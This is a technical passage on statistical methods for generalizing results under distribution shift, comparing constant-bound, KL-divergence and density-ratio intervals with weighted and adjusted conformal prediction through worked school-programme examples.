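With many covariates, the constant-bound half-width is about t_X·s. For a plain mean under random perturbation, t_X is about equal to τ, so the worst-case interval is about 2.6 times as wide. For a treatment effect with κ = 0.07 and the worked example's values of v = 0.02 and δ² = 0.055, τ is 0.154 and t_X is 0.274, so the worst-case interval is about 1.45 times as wide.

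A more flexible classifier would increase the difference. With five uncorrelated features of the outcome instead of one, the multiplier of τ·s would rise from 2.58 to about 3.9. So even under purely random perturbation, the ratio of lengths in a test like this depends heavily on the classifier and the chosen quantile. It cannot be used to measure how much of the extra width comes from protecting against coordinated shifts.

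### The constant bound as a KL limit

Both intervals add and subtract a margin around θ̂_w, so we can find the KL radius that would give the constant bound. Take the version of the worst-case problem that holds the target's covariate distribution fixed. If the residuals are normal with the same standard deviation s at every covariate profile, the earlier solution for the normal case applies with s in place of σ_w, and the half-width is s·√(2ρ). Setting this equal to t_X·s gives

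ρ = t_X²/2.

In the worked example, t_X² is 0.075, so the constant bound is a worst-case interval with a radius of 0.0375. If the residuals are not normal, the two match only approximately, and most closely for small shifts. With a skewness of 1 and s = 2.0, the worst-case interval would extend about 0.57 above the centre and about 0.52 below it, compared with 0.55 for the constant bound.

This radius, t_X²/2, is the average covariate's contribution to the covariate divergence when the covariates are normal and uncorrelated and only their means differ. In that case, each covariate contributes half its squared standardized difference, and the constant bound allows the outcome, given the covariates, to diverge as much as the average covariate does.

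In the table, we convert the other multipliers in the same way, using t_X = 0.274 and s = 2.0. The right-hand column shows how far the share of people with some characteristic could rise from 50% if nothing else changed.

| Multiplier of t_X·s | Half-width | Equivalent KL radius | Largest share, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant bound) | 0.55 | 0.038 | 64% |
| 1.47 (0.75 times the normal quantile) | 0.81 | 0.081 | 70% |
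| 1.96 (normal quantile) | 1.07 | 0.144 | 76% |
| 2.78 (Student's t, four covariates) | 1.52 | 0.289 | 86% |

If New York's conditional divergence is below 0.0375 and the estimates are accurate, the constant-bound interval contains θ_Q whatever the direction of the shift. But random perturbation usually produces a divergence far above this radius. In the example with 100 cells, very large samples would give a t_X² of about 0.0025, so the equivalent radius is 0.00125, while the true divergence is about 0.13, about a hundred times larger. The constant bound can still work because the changes have no consistent direction and mostly cancel, and under the model this is what justifies it, not the KL guarantee.

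In practice, the approaches therefore differ mainly in how the analyst chooses the radius. An analyst with earlier trials at several sites could look for a single value of either ρ or ρ/t_X² that suits every pair. Choosing a value of ρ/t_X² this way is the same as calibrating the shift ratio. For an analyst without earlier trials, the constant bound sets ρ/t_X² to one half, while the KL approach by itself does not specify a value.

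### Choosing an interval

The formulas in the table leave out sampling error for the last three intervals. The KL half-width is for a normal φ.

| Interval | Main assumption | Data needed | Half-width | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | The populations are the same | Source outcomes and the target's sample size | 1.96·σ·√(1/n_P + 1/n_Q) | The populations differ |
| Constant bound | The unseen shift is no larger than the visible one | Source outcomes and target covariates | t_X·s | Matching hides the shift, or the shift has a direction that the covariates miss |
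| Calibrated ratio | The ratio behaves as in earlier studies | The same, plus outcomes from earlier studies at several sites | A multiple of t_X·s, possibly different on each side | The new study differs in kind from the earlier ones |
| KL limit | The divergence is at most ρ | Source outcomes, target covariates and a basis for choosing ρ | σ_w·√(2ρ) | ρ is too small, or φ has heavy tails |

When several sites have already run similar studies, calibrating the ratio is usually the best choice. This method has a confidence level, and its coverage came close to that level on hypotheses not used for calibration. The constant bound is more useful when there are no such studies, the two sites follow the same protocol, and nobody has selected participants to make the sites look alike or different. It is safer for treatment effects than for plain means, where its coverage is at most about 68% under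 the random perturbation model.

A KL limit makes more sense than the constant bound if recruitment quotas have made t_X uninformative. It can also be narrower when researchers have deliberately chosen varied populations. If σ_w and s are similar, a radius of 0.1 gives a shorter interval than the constant bound whenever t_X exceeds about 0.45. Covariates shifted much more than outcomes did in the deliberately varied panels of Krefeld-Schwalb and her colleagues, so a modest radius learned from some panels might work better for the others than the constant bound would.

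No direct comparison of the two approaches exists for the hardest dataset discussed so far. Jin and Rothenhäusler used income data from American states to compare their pooling methods with weighting methods, but did not include a worst-case interval. Such a comparison would be informative because the samples are so large that sampling error could account for little of the coverage. The pooling intervals also missed too often for several states, so a wider interval could do better.

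### Shifts with a known or likely direction

The extra width of a KL interval is most useful when a rule or institution selects people for a reason related to the outcome. Suppose New York has the same mix of grades as California but offers the programme only to students without a tutor. Half of California's lower-grade students lack a tutor, so within this group untutored students get a weight of 2 and tutored students a weight of 0. The weights then have a correlation of 1 with individual gains, and the group's average gain rises from 10 points to 20.

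The average gain across all New York students is also 20 points, while the reweighted estimate is 5.2. With s = 30 and otherwise similar schools, so that t_X is only 0.1, the intervals are:

| Interval | Half-width | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bound | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Normal multiplier of 1.96 | 5.9 | 11.1 |
| KL limit, ρ = 0.1 | 13.4 | 18.6 |
| KL limit, ρ = 0.15 | 16.4 | 21.6 |

Only the last interval contains the true gain. An analyst would need a radius of at least 0.12 to cover it, and could not infer that value from the recorded covariates. Someone who knew the admission rule could choose a larger radius or, better, ask for data on tutoring.

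*Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that researchers often know what kind of shift to expect. It gives the example of charter schools, where a study can leave out part of the relevant population. A study based on admission lotteries can only include schools that have more applicants than places. If these popular schools also tend to be more effective, the study will probably overstate the effect at the average charter school. Adding more students from popular schools would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

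When the direction is this clear, an analyst doesn't need the whole worst-case interval. In the worked example with ρ = 0.1, the full interval runs from −0.49 to 1.29. If the unseen shift can only lower the effect, the upper end falls to the reweighted estimate of 0.40, before allowing for sampling error. This halves the interval's width, but the lower end stays at −0.49, so the programme could still be harmful.

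Researchers can also plan for a directional shift before collecting any outcomes. The site-selection paper proposes a way to choose sites for a multi-site study with guarantees against the worst directional shift in the population that will receive the programme. For charter schools, this could mean including some less popular schools that agree to let researchers assign places at random. Outcomes from these schools would provide direct evidence about part of the population that the lottery studies miss.

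## Other worst-case limits, and intervals for one person's outcome

A KL limit restricts the total change in a population, but a rare outcome can still become much more common. With a radius of 0.1, an outcome that occurs in 1% of the reweighted source can occur in 8% of the target. Analysts who find this implausible can instead limit how much more or less likely any outcome may become. Worst-case limits can also produce an interval for one student's score.

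### The density-ratio limit Λ

Asiaee and colleagues compare the outcomes of people who have the same covariates and the same treatment. If f_P and f_Q are the densities of those outcomes in the source and target, their assumption is

1/Λ ≤ f_Q(y | x, t) / f_P(y | x, t) ≤ Λ for every outcome y.

Setting Λ = 1 gives the covariate shift assumption. At Λ = 2, each test score must be between half and twice as common among students in New York as among similar students in California.

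In New York A, the share of lower-grade students without a tutor falls from 50% to 30%, a factor of 0.6, while the share with a tutor rises by a factor of 1.4. The share of these students with any given score can't change by a larger factor than the shares of the two groups, so Λ = 1/0.6 = 1.67 is large enough. In New York B, the share of higher-grade students without a tutor doubles from 10% to 20%, so Λ may have to be as high as 2. But KL divergence is larger for A (0.058) than for B (0.027), because doubling a small group changes little of the population.

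To find the highest possible mean, we multiply the density of the highest outcomes by Λ and that of all the others by 1/Λ. Any factor in between would leave part of the allowance unused. The total probability must still be 1, so the share p of people who get the factor Λ satisfies pΛ + (1−p)/Λ = 1, which gives p = 1/(Λ+1). The highest mean is then

(1/Λ)·(mean) + (1 − 1/Λ)·(mean of the top 1/(Λ+1) of outcomes).

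In a sample, this only requires sorting the outcomes. Suppose six treated students have equal weights after adjustment for covariates and score 58, 64, 68, 72, 76 and 82, for a mean of 70. With Λ = 2, each student starts at the minimum weight of 1/12, half the original 1/6, which leaves a total weight of 1/2 to distribute. Raising the two highest scorers to the maximum weight of 1/3, twice the original, uses all of it. The highest mean is therefore (82 + 76)/3 + (72 + 68 + 64 + 58)/12 = 74.5. Raising the two lowest scorers instead gives the lowest mean, 65.5.

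If six untreated students each scored 6 points less, their mean could lie between 59.5 and 68.5. The estimated effect would be 6, but the effect could be as low as 65.5 − 68.5 = −3 or as high as 74.5 − 59.5 = 15.

Asiaee and colleagues suggest reporting Λ*, the smallest Λ at which the interval includes zero. Here Λ* is about 1.6, so the programme would still have a positive average effect if no score became more than 1.6 times as common or as rare. This statement ignores sampling error, which would be very large with twelve students. Asiaee and colleagues leave confidence intervals for the bounds to future work.

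Their algorithm is also more conservative than their definition, which requires the probabilities to add up to 1 at each covariate profile. The algorithm requires this only for a whole treatment group, so the worst case can change the mix of covariates that the weights corrected. The interval remains valid, but it is about 41% wider than it needs to be if outcomes are roughly normal and the covariates predict half the variance in outcomes.

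### Pointwise and average limits

For a normal outcome with Λ = 2, the mean of each treatment group can move by at most 0.55 standard deviations. The smallest KL limit that allows all the same distributions has a radius of 0.23, and under it the mean can move by up to 0.68 standard deviations. An analyst with good reason to believe in a particular Λ therefore gets a narrower interval by using it directly than by replacing it with a KL limit.

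The KL limit gives a narrower interval than the Λ limit when everyone's outcome changes by a similar amount. In the earlier example where New York's graders take five points off every score, a KL radius of 0.056 gives a half-width of exactly 5 points. But the change makes very low scores much more common. With a mean of 67 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of zero becomes about 4.2 times as common, so Λ must be about 4.2, which gives a half-width of about 16 points. If scores had no minimum, no finite Λ would be large enough.

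A finite Λ also prevents any outcome from disappearing from the target, while a KL limit allows this. But because no weight can exceed Λ, a finite Λ avoids the infinite worst-case means that a KL limit can give for incomes or medical costs.

Asiaee and colleagues tested their bounds only on simulated data. In their main simulation, reweighting gives an effect of 2.00 on average, but an unrecorded modifier makes the true effect in the target 2.25. Each of the 1,000 repetitions used 500 trial participants and 1,000 people from the target. For comparison, they also computed a bootstrap interval, which accounts only for sampling error, and a bound that assumes only that outcomes have a limited range.

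| Interval | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, no conditional shift | 70% | 0.80 |
| Λ = 1.2 | 69% | 0.74 |
| Λ = 1.4 | 98% | 1.36 |
| Λ = 2 | 100% | 2.76 |
| Limited range only | 100% | 14.6 |

The value Λ = 1.4 works well here even though it is too small to describe the actual shift. The true density ratio reaches about 2.3 even after excluding the most extreme 1% of outcomes. An analyst who knew this and set Λ = 2.3 would get an interval about 3.3 wide to protect against an error of 0.25.

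### Conformal prediction

Suppose a New York school wants to predict the test score of one student who will take the programme. Conformal prediction builds an interval for that score from the errors a model makes on people whose outcomes are known. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the split version, which has four steps:

1. Divide the source sample into a fitting half and a calibration half.
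2. Fit any prediction model to the fitting half.
3. Compute the model's absolute error for each of the m people in the calibration half, and sort these errors.
4. For 90% coverage, find the error in position 0.9·(m+1), rounded up, and add and subtract it from the new person's prediction.

With 99 students in the calibration half, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If the new student comes from the same population, her error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it is within the margin 90% of the time. This holds for any model, although an inaccurate one makes the interval wide. The 90% is an average over students, and coverage may be lower for some groups.

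When the covariates differ between populations, the weighted version counts each calibration error in proportion to the density ratio w(x). In the school example, a lower-grade student's error counts 3.5 times as much as a higher-grade student's. Because the new student's error is unknown, the method treats it as infinite and gives it her weight. The margin is the smallest error at which the cumulative weight reaches 90% of the total.

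Uneven weights make the margin less reliable. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that the error in coverage for a given calibration sample scales as √(E_P[w²]/m), and that no other way of choosing the margin from the same kind of errors can do better on every problem. The same E_P[w²] reduced the effective sample size from 400 Californians to about 291 in the earlier interval for an average.

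The problem is worse when a few weights are huge or the analyst has to estimate them. In *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, Wang and Goel (2026) cap the weights while fitting them and aim for slightly higher coverage to compensate. Suppose a group makes up 1% of New York's students but only 0.01% of California's, so its weight is 100. A cap of 10 leaves out about 0.9% of New York's students, and aiming for 90.9% coverage instead of 90% makes up for it. Both papers assume no conditional shift, so neither method protects against a difference in tutoring.

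### Ai and Ren's adjusted confidence level

Ai and Ren keep the weights and add protection against a conditional shift by using a higher nominal level. Suppose the weighted interval would contain a share β of New York's scores if students there responded like Californians, and contains a share z of the actual scores. For each student, we record only whether the interval contains the score. Sorting outcomes into two categories can't increase the KL divergence between the populations, so if that divergence is at most ρ,

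z·log(z/β) + (1−z)·log((1−z)/(1−β)) ≤ ρ.

The smallest z that satisfies this is the worst-case coverage. To guarantee 90%, we set z = 0.90 and look for the β at which the left-hand side equals ρ. For β = 0.95, it is

0.90·log(0.90/0.95) + 0.10·log(0.10/0.05) = −0.0487 + 0.0693 = 0.0206.

At ρ ≈ 0.021, guaranteeing 90% coverage therefore requires a nominal 95% interval. The table gives other values and the half-widths for normal errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. The right-hand column shows the smallest calibration sample size that gives a finite interval when the weights are equal.

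| ρ | Nominal level | Half-width | Calibration sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 24.7 | 9 |
| 0.021 | 95% | 29.4 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 35.9 | 60 |
| 0.144 | 99% | 38.6 | 99 |

The same argument works for other f-divergences, a family of distance measures that includes KL divergence and total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event, so the limit is added to the target coverage. With a limit of 0.05, guaranteeing 90% coverage requires a nominal level of 95%.

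Ai and Ren limit the divergence at every covariate profile, but for KL divergence and average coverage, a limit on the average across profiles is enough. The derivation above uses only the total divergence, which equals the average of the conditional divergences once the source has New York's covariates.

### How the method performed

Ai and Ren first ran a simulation with 50 covariates, ten of which affect the outcome. They used 2,000 people from each population, repeated the simulation 100 times, and aimed for 90% coverage. The conditional shift made errors larger than 1.86 standard deviations more common, by a factor of 1.59, and smaller errors slightly rarer, which gives a true ρ of 0.01. With an accurate model, ordinary weighted conformal prediction would cover about 86% of outcomes under this shift.

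Standard and weighted conformal prediction both covered less than 90%, while Ai and Ren's method covered almost exactly 90% at the correct ρ. This precision is partly due to the design, in which errors below 1.86 standard deviations make up 93.7% of the source and exactly 90% of the target, the worst case for ρ = 0.01. A different shift with the same divergence would usually leave coverage above 90%.

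An earlier method by Cauchois and colleagues, which puts a single limit on the covariate and conditional shifts together, often gave infinite intervals. In the simulation's strongest setting, two covariate means each move by 0.8 standard deviations, which alone adds 0.64 to the divergence. Guaranteeing 90% coverage then requires a nominal level of about 99.994%. A finite interval at that level needs roughly 17,000 people for calibration, and the simulation had 1,000. Correcting the covariate shift with weights avoids this problem.

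They then ran three tests based on real data, with 100 random splits each and a target of 80%:

- In data modelled on an American study of growth mindset, they predicted how 7,007 untreated students would have done with the programme, using 3,384 treated ones. They generated the outcomes themselves and hid two covariates to create a conditional shift.
- In census data, they used New Yorkers to predict whether people in South Dakota earn more than $50,000.
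- In the COVID-19 headline experiments, they used 811 participants from the original study to predict how willing 1,583 participants in the replication were to share headlines.

In all three datasets, standard and weighted conformal prediction covered less than 80%, and the method with a single limit covered much more. Ai and Ren's intervals came close to 80% for a wide range of ρ. Most of the values they tried, from 0.005 to 0.04, correspond to nominal levels between about 84% and 90%. So raising the nominal level modestly was enough for these datasets, but finding that out required the target outcomes.

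### Why t_X·s is not an interval for one person

The constant bound limits how far an average can move. For the mean score of treated students, with s = 15 and t_X = 0.274 as before, the half-width t_X·s is 4.1 points. If errors are normal, only about 22% of students score within 4.1 points of their predicted score, even when nothing has shifted. With identical populations and very large samples, t_X would approach zero and the interval would shrink to a point, but students' scores would vary just as much.

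Uncertainty about the average widens the interval for one student's score only a little. If the average shift has a standard deviation of 4.1 points, the 95% half-width rises from 29.4 to 1.96·√(15² + 4.1²) = 30.5 points.

A conditional shift can also change individual outcomes without moving the average, and no bound on the average can detect such a change. In Ai and Ren's simulation, large positive and large negative errors became more common by the same amount, so t_Y|X was zero. But 90% intervals calculated without accounting for the shift would have covered only about 86% of people.

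The same mismatch occurs for gains. With s = 30, the constant bound for the average gain is 7.6 ± 8.2, or −0.6 to 15.8. In the tutoring example, every student gains either 0 or 20 points, so this interval misses everyone who benefits from the programme. Ai and Ren build an interval for one person's gain by combining an interval for the treated outcome with one for the untreated outcome. If each has 95% coverage, the combined interval has at least 90%. If each score has a standard deviation of 15 points, the combined interval has a half-width of about 59 points, which is too wide to show whether the programme would help a particular student.

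### Choosing ρ or Λ from the covariates

An analyst who sees only the target's covariates must still choose ρ or Λ. Ai and Ren suggest using knowledge of the context, estimating ρ from a few target outcomes, or reporting intervals for a range of values. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes two procedures from Cauchois and colleagues, one based on an assumed set of directions for the shift and the other on an optimization problem. It also notes that coverage is so sensitive to the radius that one just large enough is hard to find in practice.

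Asiaee and colleagues suggest roughly gauging the size of Λ using a recorded characteristic. For example, an analyst could compare the outcomes of younger and older participants in the same treatment group and see how far the density ratio departs from 1. This gives a sense of scale for Λ but doesn't set a limit on it. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025), which uses similar comparisons for a different problem, stresses that they imply no bound on an unrecorded factor unless it is interchangeable with the recorded ones in a strong sense.

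To get ρ from the covariates, an analyst would need a rule that links visible and unseen shifts, and evidence that the rule holds for individual outcomes. The random perturbation model suggests such a rule. Coverage is the average of a variable that is 1 when the interval contains a person's outcome and 0 otherwise, so under this model, with δ² = 0.055, the coverage of a 90% interval would typically move by √0.055 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points in either direction. An analyst could estimate δ² from the covariates and raise the nominal level to allow for a drop of that size. Researchers could test the rule on the replication projects that Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler analysed, by finding the smallest ρ that gives 90% coverage for each pair of sites and checking whether it increases with t_X.

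A similar rule for Λ would be harder to justify, because Λ depends on the most extreme ratio. If a covariate is normal with the same variance in both populations, any difference in its mean makes the density ratio unbounded, so the rule would give an infinite Λ even for a trivial shift.

No method published in 2025 or 2026 seems to set ρ or Λ from covariates alone, but some recent methods use target covariates without outcomes in other ways. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) tested one on image classification, with 20 labelled images from a shifted collection and 20,000 unlabelled images from the target. When the labelled images were drawings and other renditions of objects, the average gap between actual and intended coverage fell only from 9.4 to 8.6 percentage points. With newly collected photographs, it fell from 5.8 to 3.1. The ideal version,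 which used labels from the target, had a gap of 0.3. Some of the improvement may be unrelated to the shift, because extra data would help anyway with so few labelled images.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also works with unlabelled target data. It notes that a competing method offers stronger guarantees but requires analysts to specify in advance which shifts they expect. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that if the shift is unrestricted, useful prediction sets require outcomes from the target population.

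For individual predictions, a modest number of target outcomes can make ρ unnecessary. If New York tested 99 of its own students, it could calibrate on the prediction errors for those students and get a valid 90% interval for the next student, whatever had changed between California and New York. The interval's coverage would typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90%. With nine students, the interval would still be valid on average, but its coverage would typically be off by about 9 points.
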